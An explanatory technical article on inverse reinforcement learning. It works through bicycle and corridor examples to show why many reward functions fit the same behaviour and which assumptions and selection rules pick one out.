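# Underdetermination in inverse reinforcement learning: why many reward functions fit one behaviour, and whether any can encode rules that span time

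## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to infer?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the observed behaviour of an agent assumed to pursue it. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent might take in each situation, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts from the behaviour of a demonstrator, such as a driver on a slip road or a physician choosing treatments, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

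Engineers mostly use IRL to build machines that match skilled people. AI safety researchers took it up for a more ambitious purpose, to let a machine learn what people value by watching them.

### The Markov decision process

To infer what someone wants from her actions, an observer needs a model of the situation she acts in. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the Markov decision process (MDP) as by far the most popular model. A commuter who cycles to work can illustrate all its parts.

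Each morning the commuter finds her bicycle in one of two *states*, sound or worn. In either state she can take one of two *actions*, riding it or leaving it at the repair shop and taking the bus. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. A ride on a sound bicycle is equally likely to leave it sound or worn, a ride on a worn bicycle leaves it worn, and the shop always returns it sound by the next morning. The *reward function* gives 5 for a ride on a sound bicycle, 1 for a ride on a worn one and 0 for a day on the bus. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each day she has to wait for it. Here γ is 0.5, which is unrealistically low for a commuter but keeps the arithmetic simple.

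The *return* of a run of days is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action on day $t$. If she rides on Monday, takes a worn bicycle to the shop on Tuesday and rides again on Wednesday, those three days contribute 5 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.25.

A *policy* is a way of choosing actions. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. The *action value*, written $Q$, is the expected return from taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, which an asterisk marks, the two quantities define each other:

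$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. For the commuter, the solution to these equations is $V^*$ = 8 for a sound bicycle and 4 for a worn one. A ride on a sound bicycle is worth 5 today plus half the average of 8 and 4, for a total of 8.

| State | Action | Reward today | Next morning | Action value $Q^*$ |
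| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Ride | 5 | Sound or worn, equal odds | 8 |
| Sound | Shop | 0 | Sound | 4 |
| Worn | Ride | 1 | Worn | 3 |
| Worn | Shop | 0 | Sound | 4 |

So the best policy is to ride when the bicycle is sound and visit the shop when it is worn. When the bicycle is worn, riding gives a reward of 1 that day and visiting the shop gives 0, but the shop is better overall, 4 against 3, because it brings back a sound bicycle. Finding the behaviour from a given reward is called the *forward problem*. The example also shows why an observer cannot read rewards directly from choices. One who tried would see the commuter take the bus on mornings when the bicycle is worn and wrongly conclude that she enjoys the bus more than riding a worn bicycle.

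### Markov rewards and stationary policies

"Markov" means memoryless. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) states the two assumptions this involves. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward with this property is a *Markov reward*. For example, the commuter gets her 5 for riding a sound bicycle whether the shop fixed it yesterday or last year.

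Likewise, a *stationary policy* chooses actions based only on the current state. It is *deterministic* if it always picks the same action in the same state. In any MDP with finitely many states and actions, some stationary deterministic policy maximises the expected discounted reward from every starting state. Rawat and Rust (2026) give the standard argument for this theorem in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: the equations for $V^*$ have exactly one solution, and the agent takes the best action in each state according to that solution.

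The commuter has only four stationary deterministic policies to compare. More elaborate schemes, such as visiting the shop every third day or tossing a coin after two bad rides, may tie with the best of these four but can't beat it. An agent who wants only to maximise a Markov reward never needs to remember anything the current state leaves out.

Authors differ on whether the reward may depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this makes no difference for a fixed set of transition probabilities, because one can replace the reward by its average over next states. Suppose the commuter gets 6 when the bicycle survives the ride and 4 when it wears out, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Replacing these rewards with their average, 5, leaves the value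 of every policy unchanged. But on rougher roads that wear the bicycle out nine times in ten, the average falls to 4.2, so a fixed reward of 5 is no longer equivalent to the original.

### From behaviour back to reward

In the classical version of the *inverse problem*, the observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not the reward function. The observer also has either the demonstrator's whole policy or, more realistically, a record of trajectories, such as "sound, ride; worn, shop; sound, ride". The record does not include the rewards of 5, 1 and 0. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward function that best explains the policy or the record.

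Which reward function "best explains" a demonstrator's behaviour depends on the purpose of inferring it. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward used to train a machine to imitate her need not match her real intentions, as long as it helps with the imitation, but the match matters a great deal when the aim is to understand her preferences. Learning human values requires understanding preferences, and a method that succeeds at imitation can still fail at that.

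The usual reason to infer a reward rather than copy the policy directly is transfer. Arora and Doshi credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the argument that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does, since even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless. Suppose the shop in the bicycle example hires a bad mechanic who fixes a worn bicycle only one time in four. With the same rewards as before, riding the worn bicycle is now worth 2 and going to the shop only about 1.67, so the commuter should keep riding. A machine that had copied her old policy would still go to the shop, but one that had inferred the right rewards could work out the new policy.

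### Two models of a demonstrator

An IRL method also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour arises from her reward. Skalse and Abate call this the behavioural model, and most methods use one of two kinds.

In the simpler model, the demonstrator follows an *optimal policy*, taking only actions with the highest action value. The commuter therefore rides every morning the bicycle is sound and visits the shop every morning it is worn. Because this model allows no errors, a single ride on a worn bicycle would rule out the true reward function.

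People do make mistakes, and the *Boltzmann policy* allows for them. The demonstrator may take any action, but takes better ones with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The parameter β sets how reliably the commuter makes the right choice. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she approaches the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, but it works as an inverse temperature, since a higher β means less noise. With β = 1 she rides on 98% of sound mornings, when the right choice is worth 8 and the other 4. On worn mornings the values are 4 and 3, and she chooses correctly only 73% of the time. Raising β to 3 increases that to 95%.

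Noise in the commuter's choices helps an observer. The optimal commuter shows only *which* action she values more, while the Boltzmann commuter also shows by how much, because the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the difference in their action values. An observer who knows that β is 1 and sees the Boltzmann commuter choose the shop on 73% of worn mornings can recover the gap of 1 between the action values 4 and 3. However, those action values already combine today's reward with everything that comes later.

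A model closely related to the Boltzmann policy assumes that the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus a multiple of the *entropy* of her choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The resulting formula has the same exponential form, but its "soft" action values include future entropy as well as future reward. The practical difference is often small. With a weight of 1 on the entropy, the commuter visits the shop on about 70% of worn mornings instead of 73%.

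### Where the problem came from

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces inverse reinforcement learning to control theory, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which objective a given control law was designed to optimise. Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998 and, according to Arora and Doshi, suggested that it could provide computational models of human and animal behaviour. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They intended it for apprenticeship, in which a machine acquires a skill from an expert, and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

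Economists had been working on nearly the same problem for longer, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust trace this research from Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices to John Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices and a faster estimation method by Hotz and Miller in 1993. The economists wanted to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and rarely changed the tax, so past data give little guide to what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and used those preferences to simulate behaviour under other tax rates.

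The economists also explain noisy behaviour differently. Their models assume that the person chooses optimally, but using information the economist cannot see. For example, the commuter may have ridden her worn bicycle because the buses were on strike. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if these hidden influences follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution called the Gumbel, with the right scale, the economists' model and the entropy model above give exactly the same choice probabilities. In that case, even unlimited data on her states and choices could not show whether the commuter was acting at random or responding to something the economist could not see.

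The method has had engineering successes. Arora and Doshi describe an early and influential one, in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the routes it recommended were 16 to 24% better than the earlier ones on the developers' measure of quality.

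### Learning what people value

The case for IRL in AI safety starts from how hard it is to write a good reward function by hand. Arora and Doshi consider a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. A designer might reward it for matching the speed of the traffic, but a safe merge also depends on the distance to the cars in front and behind. The designer then has to balance each correction against the others. Since even merging is awkward to specify this way, specifying human values in general looks hopeless.

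*Value alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to act in accordance with what people want. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark proposed IRL as a way to approach this problem. Kasenberg and colleagues explain that IRL is attractive because a machine could infer human values by observing humans, without its designer having to specify them in advance. In slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) made the idea part of a wider programme, in which a robot's only objective should be to realise human values as far as possible. The robot should start out uncertain what those values are and treat human behaviour as the best source of information about them.

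This requires more of the method than the helicopter or the route planner did. A route planner succeeds if people like its routes, but a machine meant to act on someone's values in situations she never demonstrated needs the right reward function, and that function must be able to represent what she cares about.

Two questions therefore come before any choice of algorithm. The first is which reward function to infer, since many always fit the same behaviour. If the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, even a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. The second is whether any Markov reward can encode a rule about the past. Kasenberg and colleagues imagine a caregiving robot that must help a patient if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. The patient signals only occasionally, so on most days the current state does not show which signal came last.

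## Why do many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

An observer could watch a perfect demonstrator forever and still find many reward functions that fit its behaviour. Ng and Russell call this problem *degeneracy* in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that it persists even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour, so a shortage of data can't be the cause. A corridor with three cells is enough to show the actual cause.

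### Five rewards for one corridor

The cells A, B and C stand in a row. An agent can move left or right. A move left from A runs into the wall and leaves the agent at A, and the episode ends when the agent enters C. The discount factor is 0.9. An observer sees the agent go right every time, from A and from B. All of these reward functions would explain what she sees:

- The *goal reward* pays +1 for entering C and nothing for any other move.
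- The *tenfold reward* pays +10 for entering C and nothing for any other move.
- The *zero reward* pays nothing for any move.
- The *step cost* charges 1 for every move, including the move into C.
- The *shaped reward* pays +4.5 for moving from A to B, −4 for entering C, −5 for moving back from B to A, and 0 for running into the wall.

Under the goal reward, moving right from B earns 1 at once. Moving right from A earns nothing yet but puts the agent at B, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A move left from either cell earns nothing and puts the agent at A, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Right therefore beats left in both cells. The same method gives the other action values:

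| Reward function | Left from A | Right from A | Left from B | Right from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal reward | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Tenfold reward | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step cost | −2.71 | −1.9 | −2.71 | −1 |
| Shaped reward | 0.81 | 0.9 | −4.19 | −4 |

The shaped reward is the least obvious of these. It produces exactly the same behaviour as an agent that only wants to reach C. Going right from A brings 4.5 and then a loss of 4 one step later, for a total of 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9. Turning back at B gives a reward of −5 and puts the agent at A, for a total of −5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −4.19, slightly worse than the −4 for continuing to C. Someone who read these numbers as the agent's tastes would conclude that it likes B, dislikes C, and enters C only because turning back is worse.

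The zero reward fits in a weaker sense. Going right is optimal under it, but so is everything else.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal, for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $a_1$ be the action the demonstrator takes in each state, $R$ the list of rewards for all states, and $P_a$ the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on robot learning, starts the derivation from the equations for an optimal policy. The agent collects the present state's reward whatever it does, so the choice of action matters only through the next state. Taking $a_1$ is therefore optimal if it leads to next states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action does:

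$$P_{a_1} V \succeq P_a V$$

The symbol ⪰ means that the inequality holds in every state. The value of always taking $a_1$ satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives the condition in the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) presents:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

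For the corridor, suppose the agent collects $R_A$, $R_B$ or $R_C$ on each visit to a cell and nothing follows C. The matrix condition then comes down to two inequalities, one for choosing right at A and one for choosing right at B:

$$0.1\,R_B + 0.09\,R_C \ge R_A, \qquad 0.19\,R_C \ge R_A + 0.9\,R_B$$

A reward of 1 at C and 0 elsewhere passes both tests. So does −1 at A and B with 0 at C, which is the step cost written as a reward on states, and so does 0 everywhere. (The shaped reward depends on where the agent came from, so rewards on states alone can't express it.)

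The *feasible reward set* is the set of all reward functions under which the assumed model of the demonstrator predicts the observed behaviour. For an optimal demonstrator, Ng and Russell's condition describes this set completely. Both inequalities are linear and have no constant term, so if two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The condition can therefore never single out one non-zero reward. Its linearity makes the set easy for a computer to search, given a rule for choosing among its members.

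### Potential shaping

The numbers in the shaped reward come from a general recipe. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its *potential*, and add the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Applying this to the goal reward, with potentials of 0 at A, 5 at B and 0 at C, gives the shaped reward. The reward for moving from A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The reward for moving from B to C is 1 + 0 − 5 = −4, and for moving from B back to A it is 0 + 0 − 5 = −5.

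The agent receives a reward of 4.5 on entering B and loses 5 when it leaves, in whichever direction. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 5 one step later is equivalent to losing 4.5 now, so the agent neither gains nor loses by passing through B.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that this kind of change always preserves the best policy. The proof adds up the extra payments along any run of $n$ steps. Each potential enters once as income and once as repayment, so everything in the middle cancels:

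$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. In the corridor, both action values at B drop by 5 and the gap between them stays at 0.19.

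The potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, because no later step can cancel what the potential added to the reward on entry. Suppose C had a potential of −2 and the other cells 0. The reward for entering C would then be 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the agent would do better to stay out.

Adding the same constant to every reward needs similar care. In an environment that never ends, this is shaping with equal potentials everywhere, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best. The corridor, however, ends at C. Adding 1 to the goal reward at every step would make wandering between A and B forever worth 10, compared with 2 for entering C from B, so the agent would never finish.

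Within this corridor, wanting to reach C and wanting the walk to be over are the same motive up to scaling and shaping, although the goal reward and the step cost look different. Multiplying the goal reward by 9 and shaping it with a potential of 10 at A and B gives every move a reward of −1, which matches the step cost. The move into C gives 9 − 10 = −1, and any other move gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.

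Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping or a positive linear change may alter the best policy. In a known environment, many other changes leave the best policy the same. For example, adding a penalty of 3 to the goal reward for stepping back from B doesn't stop the agent from going right, since it never makes that move. The penalty widens the gap at B from 0.19 to 3.19 but leaves the gap at A at 0.09. Shaping changes no gap and scaling multiplies every gap by the same factor, so neither could produce this result.

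### What an optimal demonstrator leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues set out to list, for each source of data, every change to the reward that would leave the data unchanged, even with an unlimited supply.

For an optimal demonstrator in a known environment, they prove that the observer can't distinguish the true reward $R_1$ from another reward $R_2$ if and only if there is a number $\Psi(s)$ for each state such that

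$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action under $R_1$. The expectation is over next states. The theorem amounts to a recipe for writing down every fit. Pick any value for each state, set the rewards of the observed actions so that they deliver that value, and give every other action anything less.

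In the corridor, one might pick a value of 10 for A and 20 for B. The reward for moving right must then be 20 from B and 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 from A. The reward for running into the wall can be anything below 1, and the reward for turning back at B can be anything below 11. A reward function can therefore give −8 for moving right from A, which the observer sees, and +10 for turning back at B, which she never sees, and still explain the behaviour as well as the goal reward does. Watching an optimal agent does not determine the reward for any of the corridor's four possible moves.

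The theorem assumes that a demonstrator with several equally good actions sometimes takes each one. This rules out the zero reward, because an agent with that reward would sometimes go left. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that without the assumption, the zero reward is consistent with any policy. They also grant that the assumption may be demanding, but think its failure does little harm, at least when the goal is to compute a good policy, because the learned reward still won't make a bad action look optimal.

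Even more reward functions fit a record of trajectories, because an optimal agent may never enter some states. Suppose every episode starts at B, and the agent steps into C and never visits A. Running into the wall at A could then give a reward of 1 every time, which makes the value of A 10, as long as stepping from B to A gives a reward below −8. Rewards inside unvisited states can take almost any value, provided the moves into those states are unattractive enough to explain why the agent stays away.

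### What a noisy demonstrator adds

A demonstrator who makes mistakes gives away more. If the agent in the corridor follows a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, it goes right this often:

| Reward function | Right from A | Right from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal reward | 52% | 55% |
| Tenfold reward | 71% | 87% |
| Zero reward | 50% | 50% |
| Step cost | 69% | 85% |
| Shaped reward | 52% | 55% |

An observer who knows β and has enough data can now tell all of these apart, except for the goal reward and the shaped reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and *redistribution*, which means moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. In the corridor, each move has only one possible outcome, so redistribution can change only the rewards for impossible moves.

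The proof uses the gaps between action values in each state, which an observer can recover from a Boltzmann agent's choices. Two rewards that produce the same Boltzmann policy must produce the same gaps, so their action values can differ only by a constant in each state. Shaping one of the rewards with those constants as potentials makes the action values equal. The expected rewards are then equal too, because the expected reward for an action is its action value minus the expected discounted value of the next state.

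In the corridor, the percentages fix a gap of 0.09 at A and 0.19 at B. Two of the four unknowns, the values of the cells, remain free. The observer gets the goal reward if she assumes values of 0.9 for A and 1 for B, and the shaped reward if she assumes 0.9 and −4.

The fine of 3 for turning back at B would not change an optimal agent's behaviour, but it would make a Boltzmann agent turn back less often. A reward learned from a flawless expert can therefore be good enough to act on but still predict poorly how often a fallible person will make mistakes.

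The theorem behind this advantage assumes that the observer knows β and has unlimited data. If the observer has to estimate β, the scaling ambiguity returns, because the tenfold reward with β = 0.1 and the step cost with β = 1/9 both give the same percentages as the goal reward with β = 1. Even if β is known to be 1, the percentages at A under the goal reward and the zero reward differ by only about two points, and an observer would need to see about 2,000 choices there before that difference reached two standard errors.

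Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the entropy model of the demonstrator. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the formulation of IRL based on this model the most popular. Economists reached the result earlier. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, in dynamic discrete choice, rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential. Cao and her co-authors later gave the result for the entropy model.

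Most of these proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, so they don't cover a robot arm with continuous joint angles and torques. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to Borel spaces, a very broad class that includes continuous states and actions. It does this for the entropy model with a fixed number of steps.

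They also study how quickly demonstrations narrow down a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, which is faster than earlier guarantees for IRL. But they measure that error by how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. A change of weights that amounts to shaping doesn't worsen the fit, so it adds nothing to the measured error, and extra demonstrations can't rule it out.

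One step in their argument sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator chooses it. With a weight of 1 on entropy, the entropy model then predicts exactly the observed policy, and every state has a value of zero. An IRL program that returned this reward would imitate the demonstrator perfectly but would reveal nothing about her except which actions she tends to take.

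### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity is not a problem for some purposes. Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. They show that demonstrations from an optimal, Boltzmann or entropy-model agent are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the agent gave them. For example, a machine that will only ever walk the same corridor will go right every time, whether it uses the goal reward, the step cost or the shaped reward.

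The ambiguity becomes harmful when the reward is put to another use. Scaling the learned reward is harmless while it is the machine's only reward. But suppose a designer adds a penalty of 5 for entering C while the floor there is wet. The machine stays out under the goal reward, since 1 − 5 is negative, but enters under the tenfold reward, since 10 − 5 is positive. Similarly, if a machine adds up the rewards it has inferred for two people, the arbitrary scales of those rewards determine whose wishes prevail.

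New options cause trouble as well. Give the agent an extra action at A, "leave", which ends the episode in one step. Under the goal reward, leaving pays 0 and walking to C is worth 0.9, so the agent walks. Under the step cost, leaving costs 1 and walking to C costs 1.9, so the agent leaves. Moving the exit to B catches out a different reward:

| Reward function | Exit at A: go on or leave | Exit at B: go on or leave |
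| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal reward | 0.9 against 0, goes on | 1 against 0, goes on |
| Tenfold reward | 9 against 0, goes on | 10 against 0, goes on |
| Zero reward | 0 against 0, tie | 0 against 0, tie |
| Step cost | −1.9 against −1, leaves | −1 against −1, tie |
| Shaped reward, with 0 for leaving | 0.9 against 0, goes on | −4 against 0, leaves |

This is consistent with the theorem that scaling and shaping never change the best policy, even though the step cost is only a scaled and shaped version of the goal reward. The theorem requires the shaping to cover every move, including new ones. Shaped consistently, the step cost would include a penalty of 10 for leaving from A, the shaped reward would include a penalty of 5 for leaving from B, and in both cases the agent would go on to C. But a machine can't learn those penalties from the demonstrations, because nobody ever took the exit. "Every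 move has a penalty of 1" and "every move has a penalty of 1, except leaving, which has a penalty of 10" fit the demonstrations in the old corridor equally well.

A change in the environment can cause a similar failure even when the agent has no new options. Suppose the floor at A becomes slippery, so that a move right succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent at A. With the goal reward, the agent should keep trying to go right. But suppose a machine has learned the shaped reward as a table of states and actions: 4.5 for going right from A, −4 for going right from B, −5 for turning back, and 0 for running into the wall. In the old corridor, this table was indistinguishable from the original because the action determined the next cell. On the slippery floor, the machine collects 4.5 for every attempt to go right from A, including the failures. Its best policy is to go right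 from A, turn back as soon as it reaches B, and repeat, so it never enters C.

Rewards that depend on the next state avoid this problem, since the machine would then collect 4.5 only for reaching B. But they allow reward to be redistributed among the possible next states, which can be worse. Suppose a sound bicycle is equally likely to survive a ride or wear out. The commuter would make the same choices if she got 105 when it survived and −95 when it wore out, instead of 5 for every ride on a sound bicycle. On rougher roads, where it wears out nine times in ten, those two rewards average −75. If they were swapped, the average would be +85.

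Skalse and colleagues prove this as a theorem. When transition probabilities change, some reward function that fits the old behaviour will give the affected actions whatever average reward we choose. The theorem holds for any data that can be computed from the action values, so it covers all the demonstrators considered here. This is troubling for IRL, which is usually justified by the claim that a learned reward transfers to new environments.

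The theorem proves that badly behaved fits exist, but not that an algorithm will pick one. A program with any preference for small or simple rewards is unlikely to choose 105 and −95 over a plain 5. The theorem also requires a reward that can vary with the next state. If rewards depend only on states and actions, redistribution is no longer possible, but shaping is, and the slippery corridor shows that shaping can be enough to mislead a machine. In either case, the demonstrations alone guarantee nothing about a changed environment, where the machine's behaviour depends on which fit its algorithm selects.

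## What must be assumed to pick out one reward function?

An IRL program that returns a single reward function relies on two kinds of assumption. *Modelling assumptions* about the demonstrator and her surroundings turn her behaviour into conditions that a reward function must meet. Many reward functions meet those conditions, so the program also needs a *selection rule* to pick one. A modelling assumption can be false of a given person, and her behaviour can be evidence against it. The selection rule chooses among reward functions that all fit her behaviour, so no further demonstration in the same environment can show that it chose wrongly.

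### Modelling assumptions

All methods start by assuming how the demonstrator's choices depend on reward. If she is optimal, her choices give linear inequalities like those for the corridor, which a computer can solve quickly. If she is noisily optimal, each reward function gives her recorded choices a probability, and the observer can compare reward functions by how well they predict those choices. Neither model fits a smoker who wants to quit but smokes most days, since both imply that the demonstrator takes the better action more often than the worse one.

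Rawat and Rust also question whether the entropy model describes people, because it's unclear why anyone should care how unpredictable her own choices are. They mention a more plausible reading, in which entropy stands for the cost of learning about the options, but that reading covers only one-off decisions.

The observer also needs the transition probabilities to calculate where every action can lead, including actions the demonstrator never takes. The observer has to assume that the demonstrator believes in the same probabilities, which is false for a driver who makes a long detour because she wrongly thinks a bridge is closed. The observer may even be unsure which actions are available. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, point out that an analyst does not see which routes a traveller considered.

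Knowing the discount factor γ keeps the conditions on the rewards linear, because an unknown γ would multiply the unknown rewards. But someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, and also prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. No single daily discount factor fits both choices, since the first requires a value below about 0.91 and the second requires a value above it.

If the reward is fixed, the observer can pool choices from different days. Pooling would be a mistake with a commuter who takes up cycling to save money and gradually comes to enjoy it.

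The state must also contain everything that matters to the demonstrator's choice, so that the observer can analyse each decision without looking at what led up to it. Tran and colleagues write that memory, habitual plans and information the analyst can't see break this assumption. The economists' models do allow for hidden information, but Rawat and Rust's version requires the hidden influences to be new in each period and to depend on the past only through the visible state. A one-day bus strike meets this requirement, but a week-long strike meets it only if the state records the strike. The same assumption also causes problems for rules about the past.

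Finally, many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, such as speed or distance from the kerb, which greatly reduces the number of unknowns. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) had an agent move around a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They divided the grid into 64 square blocks and gave each block one feature, so their program had to find 64 weights instead of 16,384 separate rewards. A weighted sum can't describe a driver who is happy to drive in rain or in the dark but hates doing both at once, unless someone includes "rain in the dark" as a feature.

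### The largest margin

The selection rule in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* prefers rewards under which the demonstrator's choices are clearly better than the alternatives. In each state, it measures how much more valuable the next state is, on average, after the demonstrator's action $a_1$ than after the next-best action. It adds up these margins and subtracts a penalty for large rewards:

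$$\max_R \;\sum_s \min_{a \neq a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

Here $P_a(s)$ is the row of the transition matrix for state $s$, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search covers only rewards that satisfy the optimality condition. It also needs a cap on each reward, because without one, doubling the rewards would double the margins and there would be no maximum (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). According to The Gradient, the penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states.

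In the corridor, with rewards on states, the margins at A and B are the gaps between the two sides of Ng and Russell's inequalities. Their sum is 0.28*R*<sub>C</sub> − 0.8*R*<sub>B</sub> − 2*R*<sub>A</sub>. So with a cap of 1, a reward of −1 at A adds 2 to the total, a reward of −1 at B adds 0.8, and a reward of 1 at C adds only 0.28. Each of them costs λ. The rule therefore includes each one only if it adds more than it costs:

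| Penalty λ | Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.28 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.28 to 0.8 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the step cost. The goal reward, which is 1 at C and 0 elsewhere, does not appear at any penalty. If the agent's true reward were the goal reward, an observer using this rule would never identify it, however long they watched.

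The rule excludes the zero reward as long as λ is below 2, because the zero reward has no margin. But the demonstrations provide no evidence for a margin. Suppose one machine in the corridor plans its route to C, while another has no goal and goes right because its motor only turns one way. Their records are identical, so the rule returns the same non-zero reward for both, even though the second machine has no goal for that reward to describe. Raising λ above 2 makes the rule select the zero reward for both, although their behaviour hasn't changed.

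Skalse and colleagues' assumption about indifferent agents would also exclude the zero reward, but an agent that sticks to one of several equally good actions out of habit violates it. The original abstract describes the selection rules only as "natural heuristics".

The Indian Institute of Science's *Lecture 23* presents another version of the rule, which measures the margin between whole policies. It maximises the gap in return between the demonstrator's policy and the second-best one.

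### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine that performs as well as the demonstrator, whether or not it finds her true reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The expected return of a policy π is then

$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

A policy's *feature expectations*, $\mu(\pi)$, are the discounted totals of each feature it accumulates. If a machine's feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's, its return is within ε of hers for every weight vector of length at most 1. The machine therefore does nearly as well as she does on her own reward, even if that reward remains unknown.

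The algorithm finds such a machine as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

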